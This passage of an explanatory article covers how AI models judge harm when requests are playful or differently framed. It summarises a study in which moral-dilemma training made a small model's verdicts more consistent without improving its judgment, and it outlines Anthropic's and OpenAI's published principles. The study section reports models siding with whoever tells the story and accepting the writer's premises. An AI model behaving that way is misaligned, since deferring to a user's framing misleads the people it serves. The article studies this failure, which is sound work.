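None of the raters were children. Adults can judge whether an advertisement seems aimed at toddlers, but they may be poor judges of what a toddler will find frightening or fun to copy. For material that children will see, informed human judgment needs evidence from children or from people who study them.

### When consistency improves and judgment doesn't

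In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) show why training a model to give steadier answers may not get around these disagreements. They trained a small Google model, Gemma-4 4B, on 156 moral dilemmas from classic novels. The model wrote several arguments about each dilemma and compared them in pairs, and the training rewarded the arguments the model judged better.

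They then tested the model on new material. In one test, it chose between two courses of action in morally ambiguous situations, and the researchers swapped the order of the options. Another used advice posts, told from either side of a dispute, to check whether the model sided with whoever told the story and whether it accepted the writer's assumptions. In the last, it picked the moral of a fable from five choices.

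| Result (%) | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Changed verdict when the options swapped places | 14.3 | 6.6 |
| Sided with the storyteller from both sides | 45.3 | 44.0 |
| Accepted the writer's framing | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Chose the correct moral of a fable | 56.5 | 53.4 |

The model's verdicts became much more consistent, but its judgment didn't improve. It was about as likely to side with the storyteller as before, slightly more likely to accept the writer's framing, and slightly worse at understanding fables. The increase also appeared when a larger model regraded the framing results.

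Showing the untrained model four worked examples had a more extreme effect. The model changed its verdict in only 2.1% of cases when the options swapped places, but accepted the writer's framing in 29.0% of posts. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model under pressure to reach a verdict may accept the easiest premise available, usually the one the user supplied.

This matters for playful requests because a joke can also introduce the premise that nothing serious is at stake. A model could learn to reach the same verdict in every tone and still accept that premise whenever someone states it. The trained model may also be more consistent on only one task. When it compared pairs of arguments written by people, its preference changed with their order in 38.5% of cases, up from 29.9% before training.

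The experiment tested one small model and varied the order of options, not register. The researchers also rewarded good arguments instead of training directly for consistency, so a method that targeted register might work differently. But a falling flip rate isn't enough to show that a model judges harm better, since the rate could also fall if the model had only become less lenient.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

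Developers' published principles combine fixed rules with judgment. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic mainly explains why it wants certain behaviour, but keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. For creative work, Anthropic asks Claude to weigh the work's value against the possibility that someone is using it as a shield for harmful aims. By that principle, Claude should consider a request more carefully when it is framed as a story, but should not grant it for that reason.

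Under the constitution, Claude should adjust its behaviour when there are signs that it is talking with a minor, but should not assume someone's age from inconclusive evidence. A childlike voice is often inconclusive on its own, but there is more reason for extra care if the user also mentions a primary school teacher.

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, in October 2026. The Spec now has five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI keeps firm boundaries but wants its models to use judgment when their instructions don't cover a case. For the parody cigarette advertisement, faithfulness to intent would be a reason to make the joke, while harm minimisation would be a reason to ask where the picture will appear.

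Researchers can test the firm rules in these policies differently from the parts that call for judgment. A firm rule against a dangerous method should hold in any tone, so a model that breaks it when the tone changes has failed. Where a company asks for judgment, it may have intended the model to answer a playful request differently, so researchers have to assess whether each answer was appropriate.
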